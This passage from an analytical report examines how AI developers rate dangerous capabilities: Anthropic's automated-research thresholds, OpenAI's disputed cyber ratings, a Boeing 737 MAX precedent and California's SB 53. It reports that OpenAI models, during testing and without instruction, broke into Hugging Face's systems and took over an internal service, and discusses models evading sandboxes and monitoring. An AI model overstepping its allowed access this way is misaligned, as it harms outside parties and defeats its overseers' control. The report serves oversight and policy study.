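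Anthropic surveyed a wider group the second time because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, so their answers could exaggerate what the model can do across the company. But heavy users also know best how to get good work out of the model, and Anthropic admitted that people without much experience of a model find it hard to judge. The average reported productivity gain fell from 220% to 152%, although Opus 4.6 was the stronger model overall, and Anthropic attributed the lower figures to the change in respondents. However, the five yes answers also came from the wider group, so the change did not make every result more reassuring for the company.

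The commercial pressure in this case was also weak. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written argument that the risk from a model pursuing its own goals was acceptably low. Anthropic had promised when it released Opus 4.5 to write such an argument for every clearly more capable frontier model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It published the one for Opus 4.6 within days of the release. In the decision model, C was close to zero, apart from any embarrassment and the attention that a concession would have drawn to the more demanding AI R&D-5. Staff who answered a survey with "ASL 4" in its title may have thought C was larger.

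Because of that promise, Anthropic had said it did not expect its AI R&D-4 evaluations to be "load-bearing" in future, and its compliance with its policy did not depend on them. But when it rewrote the policy in February and began publishing Risk Reports, it needed a basis for rating the risk from automated research, and it relied mainly on the survey.

Immature methods explain much of this. Nobody had a good way to test whether a model can do a job that lasts months, and Anthropic's first attempts were crude. Haste may have contributed, since Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 itself to repair the testing software and analyse results "under time pressure". The one-sided follow-up fits motivated reasoning, but Anthropic itself published the original 11–3–2 split. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but described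 Anthropic's process as "breaking down". Elsewhere in the same series, thezvi added that every other developer's system was worse.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Later in 2026, Anthropic moved from asking whether a model could replace a junior researcher to asking whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of research. This change partly answers METR's objection to the logic, because AI could double the pace while people still chose the direction.

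The change started before METR published. Anthropic had already shown METR its models' results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, and had told METR about efforts to monitor whether improvement was accelerating. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview includes results from the company's own version of the index. A combined score is harder to saturate than a single test, and a company can track how fast it rises from one model to the next.

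The new test is clearer than either of the old thresholds. A doubling either happens or does not, whereas it is a matter of opinion whether a model could replace someone in three months with tools that nobody has built yet. The doubling also puts a number on the "dramatic acceleration" of AI R&D-5.

It is probably also harder for a model to meet than AI R&D-4. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that the pace of research depends equally on what the staff get done and on the computing power available for experiments, so that

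pace = √(staff output × computing power).

If AI doubles staff output, as the median respondent estimated in both surveys, and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by only 41%. Doubling the pace would require four times the staff output. A model could therefore replace every junior researcher at the company and still not meet the new test, if senior staff or a shortage of chips limited the pace. This means Anthropic can keep concluding for longer than under AI R&D-4 that its models lack the dangerous capability. Fewer safeguards depend on that conclusion than one might expect, if Anthropic keeps its promise to write the safety argument for each new frontier model whatever it concludes.

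Requiring the change to be "sustained" also delays the answer. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month and each measurement can be off by three points. If the pace doubles, the index will be only three points above its old trend after three months, which could still be measurement error. Showing that the change has lasted would take longer. Meanwhile, the company would keep its conclusion even though the acceleration had already begun. METR had asked for evidence that gives earlier warning, such as changes in how efficiently Anthropic trains its models or in how much it spends on research.

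Explaining a rise in a company's internal index also takes judgement. Progress can speed up because the company buys more chips or hires more people, so a developer that wants to keep its conclusion can attribute the rise to them. Outsiders would find that hard to dispute if they could see neither the index nor the company's spending.

Anthropic has a simpler argument for a model that is not its strongest. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable one. Like the comparison of Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5.5, this argument is only as reliable as Anthropic's judgement of the stronger model.

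Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less conviction than before because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic's summary table in February had rated that risk "very low", so the rating may have risen a step. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was seeing signs that its models' ability to do autonomous research was accelerating. Anthropic can report such signs honestly and still keep its conclusion under a test that requires a sustained doubling.

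## Disputes over OpenAI's cyber ratings in 2026

A rating can depend on how a threshold is worded, even when nobody disputes what the model did. In 2026 critics twice accused OpenAI of reading the cybersecurity rules in its Preparedness Framework too narrowly. The February dispute was over what a High rating requires, and the July dispute was over whether two models had reached Critical.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

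On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence for the rating but could not rule it out, because the model had reached the warning score on all three of the company's cyber tests. Sam Altman was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the first model that "hits 'high'".

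The evidence for a High rating was mixed, and OpenAI chose the cautious rating when it could have defended a lower one. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had kept the predecessor below High because its attacks were not consistent enough, but on the consistency test the new model scored 90% and the predecessor 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference was about three attempts out of 102. In tests by an outside security lab, the new model solved none of the lab's multi-stage attack scenarios.

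The dispute was about one of the safeguards that should follow from a High rating. In the framework, OpenAI required "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of such models. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, which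 it believed the model lacked. In the system card, OpenAI had already called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

### What the framework requires

The words "in conjunction with" appear in a column of the framework that describes risks. OpenAI warned there that a model able to get past its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk if it also had long-range autonomy. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, does not repeat the condition about autonomy.

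OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, since the safeguards exist to counter that risk. But a rule can apply more broadly than its purpose requires, just as a speed limit outside a school applies during the holidays unless the sign makes an exception.

A second passage is harder to interpret. In a table of less developed risk categories, OpenAI wrote that a model with High capability in any main category requires a report on misalignment safeguards. Taken alone, this supports the Midas Project, but it appears as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI may have meant only autonomous models. Read literally, the passage would also cover models rated High only in biology, although the main table requires no misalignment safeguards for them. OpenAI therefore had some grounds for calling the framework ambiguous.

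An appendix to the framework comes closest to settling the matter. It lists several claims a developer can establish to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which the developer supports with tests of long-range autonomy. A model without such autonomy might therefore need no other protection, much as OpenAI argued, but the company would first have to show that the model lacked it.

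OpenAI could not show this. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on stand-ins. It also monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it acknowledged would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report. The two readings might have led to the same result if OpenAI had had good tests, but without them the outcome depended on where the burden of proof lay.

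OpenAI applied two standards of proof in the same card. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that capability. The second standard exempted the company from a requirement that its monitoring could not yet meet. This difference in standards is the kind one would expect from motivated reasoning. As a result, OpenAI still concluded that the model was incapable in one area, in a release that seemed to have given up such conclusions.

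The conclusion about autonomy may still have been right. OpenAI told Nolan that its stand-in tests and internal experts supported it. Under the framework, a model has long-range autonomy only if it can carry out a whole severe attack by itself, deceiving people where necessary. Working for a long time on a technical problem does not establish that ability, though the Midas Project pointed out that the previous model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress over tens of hours of work.

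The timing also has an innocent explanation, because people often notice faults in a rule when they first apply it. But OpenAI had predicted in its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that its models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". It could have clarified the rule then, before it knew which model would benefit.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both found the wording unambiguous. She was writing for the Midas Project, which had made the accusation. She also notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a developer releases a model. The critics have the better reading of the main rule, but OpenAI disclosed the problem in its own system card, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide it.

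### Whether the Hugging Face models reached Critical

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers. Two days before the intrusion, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated Sol High in cybersecurity but below Critical.

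A model can reach Critical by meeting either of two criteria, one on zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not know about) and the other on whole attacks. The table compares OpenAI's wording with what the company and Hugging Face have made public.

| Route | Wording in the framework | Public facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "functional zero-day exploits" | The models found and used previously unknown flaws | Yes |
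| 1 | "of all severity levels" | The framework does not define the levels | Unclear |
| 1 | "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | The models entered parts of Hugging Face, parts of OpenAI and a few outside accounts | Doubtful |
| 1 | "without human intervention" | Nobody directed the attack | Yes |
| 2 | "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" | OpenAI wrote of "novel attack paths", and its framework gives attacks with new zero-days as an example of novelty | Probably |
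| 2 | "against hardened targets" | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but some of its users' login details were already public | Arguable |
| 2 | "given only a high level desired goal" | The models had test problems to solve, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face | Yes |

Several experts thought the models had met the definition of Critical, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it looked "awfully like" the research model had. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading would put the models at Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network was more careful, arguing that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

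Johnston also acknowledged that OpenAI could disagree, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the flaws the models used might not include the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system. But that requirement applies only to the first of the framework's two routes to Critical. The routes are joined by "or", so a model that does not meet the requirement can still reach Critical through the second.

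On the second route, OpenAI's best argument rests on the word "hardened", which the framework does not define. The High threshold already covers attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so Critical presumably requires better-defended ones. Hugging Face had a working security team, and the models still got deep into its production systems before the team stopped them. Security experts could honestly disagree about whether Hugging Face was more than "reasonably hardened".

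OpenAI could also object that the definition describes one model, whereas many copies of two models shared what they learned. This defence is weak because an attacker could run many copies too, and the framework calls for tests that approximate everything such an attacker could get out of a model.

The case against Sol's rating is much weaker than the case about the research model. Sol mostly repeated steps that the research model had worked out, and it failed to get some of the wider access it tried for. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes zero-day flaws that Sol found in widely used software and mobile devices. But Sol's success rate was low, and the older GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws. Sol could have taken part in the intrusion and still been below Critical.

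### How OpenAI answered

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" but gave no rating for the research model. When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, a spokesperson did not answer but promised a technical report. A week after its first statement, OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee would review the matter under the framework after the investigation was complete.

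The technical report, published on 26 August, focuses on security and alignment lessons. None of its ten sections is about ratings, and OpenAI's description of the two models covers what each did but does not give either a capability level.

OpenAI's clearest answer was indirect: its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, called Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level", which implies that the research model had not reached it. OpenAI also kept an updated version of Sol at High in August. But readers cannot tell from the statement about Astra which part of the definition the research model failed to meet.

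OpenAI's silence in the first days was reasonable because it was still finding out what had happened. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, much as a Critical rating would have required, so withholding the label spared it few restrictions on that model. Withholding it might have mattered more for other models, since a Critical rating would have raised the question of whether similar work also had to stop. Any such advantage ended in early August, when OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

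### Narrow readings

A developer can keep its conclusion without denying anything its model did. In July, OpenAI could accept every fact about the break-in and still hold that the definition of Critical required more. In February, it conceded the High level but read the framework as requiring less. In the decision model, reading the threshold narrowly avoids the cost C altogether, while reading the requirements narrowly reduces it.

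Better capability tests would not prevent either move, because the argument is about what words mean, and it tends to shift from one word to another. After the break-in, Johnston told Nolan that a model that had worked for days without direction "clearly has long-range autonomy", so the safeguards disputed in February should now apply even on OpenAI's reading. But those safeguards are for "large-scale" internal deployment, and OpenAI reports that only a small number of its staff used the research model. The company could agree that the model has long-range autonomy and still hold that the safeguards are not required.

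OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model also gives the company some discretion. After OpenAI's August announcement about Astra, Axios reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. The halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, so the company can resume work soon if it writes its standards quickly. That is a fair reading of the text, though probably not what most people would expect from a promise to halt.

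### What an incident can show that tests cannot

OpenAI listed only one test under the Critical threshold for Sol. It measured whether the model could find flaws in well-defended software, such as web browsers, and turn them into working attacks. Sol kept up this research for days and found promising leads, but it never produced a complete attack. OpenAI took this as evidence against a Critical rating.

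That test mainly concerns the first route. A company's network gives an attacker many more openings than a browser does, and one may be enough. A model can therefore fail to break a browser and still break into a company. OpenAI had warned when it introduced Sol that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used". Unlike the test, the break-in involved live systems and real defenders, and the models had no source code to study.

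It also showed that the models would attack an outside company, without being asked, to solve a test problem. Capability tests could not have shown this, because they measure whether a model can carry out an attack when someone tells it to. In February, OpenAI had reported no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, was inclined to act against its developer's wishes.

An incident is a poor guide to how reliably a model can do something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of breaking into a company in any one test run, and its developer carries out 10,000 runs. The chance of at least one break-in is

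1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%.

The public would see a successful attack but not the thousands of failures. OpenAI reports that its models also tried many things that did not work. The framework sets no success rate for Critical, so even a rare success may count, but a model that succeeds once in thousands of attempts poses a different danger from one that succeeds every time. Here, several copies of the models repeated parts of the attack, which makes pure luck unlikely, though the copies had shared notes.

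Knowing the outcome can also make earlier decisions look worse than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. OpenAI says the on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that models under test had taken over an internal service. Tests resumed on 7 July, and OpenAI published its rating of Sol on 9 July. The company accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

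OpenAI may not have ignored evidence against its own rating, although the order of the dates suggests it did. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood what the earlier activity meant, so the people who rated Sol may not have known either. At least part of that activity also came from the research model. It is fair to judge the rating by what OpenAI knew on 9 July, when its evidence on Sol was decent for the first route to Critical and thinner for the second.

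Hindsight can also distort judgments about February. The July break-in does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because later models carried it out. It also does not show that the disputed safeguards would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had switched off some protections to measure the models' full ability in the test, and it might have done the same under the Midas Project's reading of the rules.

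## A precedent from aviation in Boeing's classification of MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, and two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) wrongly pushed the nose down. Boeing had rated such an event below catastrophic, and kept that rating after making the function much more powerful. Investigators obtained Boeing's internal documents and could trace the rating from the design stage to its failure. Critics of AI developers' ratings usually lack such documents.

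### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. The *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier models. MCAS countered the upward push by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

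The aircraft had two sensors on its sides that measured the angle, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS would start again five seconds later.

### How a hazard class sets the design

Aviation engineers classify a possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be. The table gives the usual targets.

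| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or clearly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |

If one bad sensor reading could make a function cause a catastrophe, the function needs a second sensor or some other protection. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", so MCAS could rely on a single sensor.

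For some less usual flight conditions, Boeing used the hazardous class. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, describes how the company met the stricter target. Boeing assumed that the aircraft would be in those conditions only a thousandth of the time, so the failure itself could be as frequent as once in 10,000 hours:

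1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The panel called this approach non-standard. In its view, the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating how often a system could fail.

### Four seconds to respond

Boeing's rating of "major" depended on pilots reacting quickly and correctly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise a false activation, immediately counter it, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued.

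Boeing allowed four seconds for a pilot to respond, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so on that assumption the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees before the pilot responded. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance, which was decades old. It cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

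A rough calculation with hypothetical failure rates illustrates how reliably pilots had to recover for the single-sensor design to be safe. If a sensor gave a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in 100 failed to recover, an aircraft would crash once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. To stay within the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. The assumption that pilots would recover therefore needed much better evidence than a rule of thumb.

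Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser. A faulty sensor would also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that neither Boeing's tests nor its written safety assessment covered the combined effect of these warnings on the crew.

Boeing also had a record of a worse result, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and found the outcome "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports this result and cites a Boeing document dated 30 March 2016. One slow response doesn't establish how often crews would fail, but it was a strong reason to investigate further.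 The committee called it inexcusable that Boeing withheld the result from the FAA and its customers, though it acknowledged that the company had no duty to share it.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to those conditions. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further, by up to about 2.5 degrees per activation instead of about 0.6.

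This made the assumption about reaction time far more important. At 0.27 degrees a second, a movement of 0.6 degrees takes just over two seconds, so the first version would have finished before Boeing expected the pilot to respond. A movement of 2.5 degrees takes more than nine seconds, so a pilot who took 10 seconds to respond would face more than twice as much movement as one who took four.

Accounts differ on what Boeing reassessed. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and that the rating stayed the same. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's written safety assessment had not been updated past Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis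 of the software after Revision C. Both accounts could be true if Boeing ran the simulator sessions without writing a new analysis.

Boeing did not revise its assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. It also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would correct the aircraft after each.

Boeing had analyzed only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Since it already considered that combination catastrophic, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But with MCAS, one faulty sensor could be enough to endanger the aircraft, and a fault in one sensor is much more likely than faults in both.

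### What reached the regulator

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, as most aviation regulators do. Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA initially kept responsibility for MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe MCAS's extension to low speeds. Boeing gave the FAA a summary of its hazard analysis but left important assumptions in internal documents. The summary also arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design. Some FAA staff may have learned more in briefings, but the panel could not tell what those covered. It believed greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, which is plausible but impossible to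 test.

Boeing also wanted pilots to be able to move from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator sessions. The FAA had worried that many small changes might together require more training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for counting the changes together and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this in January 2016. Around the same time, Boeing removed MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews, with no formal process to ensure that all the relevant specialists agreed. The FAA board that assessed pilot training therefore did not fully understand the function.

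### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

The same fault had occurred on that aircraft's previous flight. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about it.

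On 7 November the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots how to recognise the failure and instructed them to cut the power. The aircraft kept flying, and its safety still depended on the crew's response. There was already reason to doubt this kind of remedy. After the crash of Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005, the FAA had required crews to put on oxygen masks when a cabin-altitude alarm sounded. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recounts that an FAA inspector later watched a US airline crew fail to put them on.

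Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew discussed the cut-off switches, and flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabiliser was already set nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the aircraft level. Shortly before the crash, electric power to the stabiliser apparently came back on and MCAS activated again.

Boeing had assumed that trained crews would handle this failure, but only one of the three crews that faced it did, and that crew had help. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but two crews failing out of three is very hard to reconcile with a design that could tolerate almost no crew failures. Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the NTSB, said the crews in the accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

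The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019. Its later review of the redesign (FAA, 2021) listed reliance on a single sensor and repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues. Air101 (2019), an aviation blog, reported that the new software would compare both sensors and block MCAS if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more. The readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian flight, so this check would have blocked MCAS on both.

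### What investigators found about commercial pressure

The strongest evidence of pressure concerns how Boeing described MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a June 2013 internal email about a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, speed trim, to avoid greater certification requirements and effects on pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan. In 2016, an employee with the same authority raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not report them to the FAA.

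The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found "signs of undue pressure" on Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and the FAA's own interviews had led to a finding and corrective action. The panel did not connect this pressure to the MCAS rating.

The committee went further and argued that competition with Airbus' A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule in ways that endangered passengers. Democratic staff wrote the report after receiving about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. They had good evidence that the pressure existed, but the claim that it also produced the "major" rating is an inference, because the 2013 email concerned the function's description and not its hazard class.

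Poor methods are enough to explain part of the rating, even without bias. The NTSB reports that Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and that these assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. An unbiased manufacturer could have made the same mistake in 2012. Boeing is harder to excuse for keeping the rating after MCAS had been expanded and a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. Motivated reasoning would explain that well, although a large organisation can also lose track of one result among thousands.

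### The prosecution and the reform law

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, in March 2022.

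In 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge rejected that deal in December. The two sides then reached a new agreement without a guilty plea, and in November 2025 the same judge dismissed the case at the department's request. Relatives of the victims asked an appeals court to overturn the dismissal. The charge concerned what Boeing's pilots told the FAA about the system, so the case never settled whether the hazard rating was honest.

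Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with their work can be fined. For new kinds of critical design features, the FAA must also check the assumptions about pilots before it delegates approval.

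### How closely AI ratings resemble the case

Several steps in the MCAS case have counterparts in AI developers' decisions.

| Boeing and MCAS | AI capability ratings |
|---|---|
| The hazard class determined how much protection MCAS needed | A capability threshold determines which safeguards a model needs |
| Boeing extended MCAS without updating the written safety assessment | Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and relied mostly on tests of the March version |
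| The simulator tests left out the alarms that a real fault would cause | Meta's cyber tests left out the tools that a real attacker would use |
| Engineers did not consider MCAS new because a military tanker already had a version of it | Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 partly because it resembled an earlier model |
| Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of speed trim, which would reduce scrutiny | OpenAI read its framework as requiring certain safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy |
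| The FAA received a summary without key assumptions | System cards rarely explain fully how the developer tried to bring out a model's abilities |

The second row is the closest match, because in both cases the developer changed the system but kept an older conclusion. AI ratings may go out of date faster, because a model can gain ability from better tools alone. The fifth row is a looser match, because OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in its system card, whereas the 2013 email was internal.

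Aviation had defined classes with numerical targets, so the review panel could identify the step where Boeing's calculation departed from normal practice. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on words such as "hardened", which leave more room for argument. Numerical targets did not prevent Boeing's mistake, though, because the company met the target for the "hazardous" class partly by multiplying in a favourable number.

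Boeing also had a regulator, the FAA, that could refuse certification and ground the fleet, while AI developers mostly apply thresholds they wrote themselves. This makes the precedent more worrying for AI, because Boeing's rating stayed in place after the evidence for it weakened, even under legal supervision. The case also suggests that having outsiders review AI ratings may not be enough if they rely on developers for information, since the FAA had strong powers but depended on Boeing for much of what it knew.

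The hazards differ because MCAS was dangerous when it malfunctioned, while a capability rating describes what a model can do when it works properly. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails and add a second one. But attackers look for the conditions in which a model helps them most, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is much less reassuring for a model. An AI developer may also have more to lose by conceding a higher rating. Boeing would have had to accept more scrutiny and perhaps more pilot training, while a Critical rating can halt a model's development.

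One famous failure is also weak evidence of how often such ratings fail. The chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that US airlines had recorded only one passenger death in more than 10 years under the same certification system. Manufacturers rated many other hazards in that time, with the same kind of delegation and under similar commercial pressure, and nobody investigates the ratings that hold up. The MCAS case shows that a manufacturer can keep a reassuring conclusion while the system it describes changes, but not that this usually happens.

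## Legal exposure for misleading statements about model capabilities

Prosecutors charged Boeing over what its pilots told the regulator, not over the hazard rating itself. Similarly, hardly any law requires AI developers to rate their models correctly, but several punish companies for misleading people. Whether these laws make it riskier for a developer to keep a doubtful conclusion that its model can't cause serious harm depends on what the developer knew and how it worded the conclusion.

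Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue publishes a system card concluding that its new model is below the threshold for dangerous cyber capability. The developer reports that the model completed three of ten simulated attacks, against a warning score of five. A week before the release, another team at the company gave the model better tools, and it completed seven. The developer left that run out of the card. Four different things could have happened:

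- The developer also wrote that no test had reached the warning score, which is a false statement of fact.
- The people who approved the card privately thought that the model was over the threshold, so they published an opinion they did not honestly hold.
- They knew about the seven successes but believed that the tools had given the model too much help. Their opinion was honest, but they omitted contrary evidence.
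- The other team's result never reached them because of a fault in a database, so they made an honest error.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to addressing this case. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also follow their own safety frameworks and may not mislead people about whether they do.

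The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model's every step might therefore fall outside the definition, although OpenAI's High threshold covers help of that kind. The imaginary developer could argue that its card was not about catastrophic risk. It would have more trouble with the ban on misleading statements about its framework, because it claimed to have applied the framework's threshold.

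Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. The honest error would probably be exempt, provided the company had a sensible system for passing on test results. The opinion that nobody held would not be exempt, because it wasn't given in good faith. The omitted test is harder to judge, because the statement was sincere but a court could still find it unreasonable to publish the three successes and leave out the seven.

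The reasonableness condition is what allows SB 53 to reach motivated reasoning, which a law against lies alone would miss.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the day they release a model. A system card can fulfil this duty, and the good-faith exception does not apply to the duty. If the better-equipped run was part of the assessment under the framework, leaving it out could be a violation even if everyone sincerely distrusted the result. But the law requires only summaries, and the developer could describe the run as an experiment outside the framework.

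Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The imaginary developer earns that much in about 26 minutes. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

The attorney general would also have to find out about the missing run. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, explains that whistleblowers can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the law. This protection covers employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents, which would probably include the team that ran the test. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so it does not protect the outside testers whom developers often hire. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower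 Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

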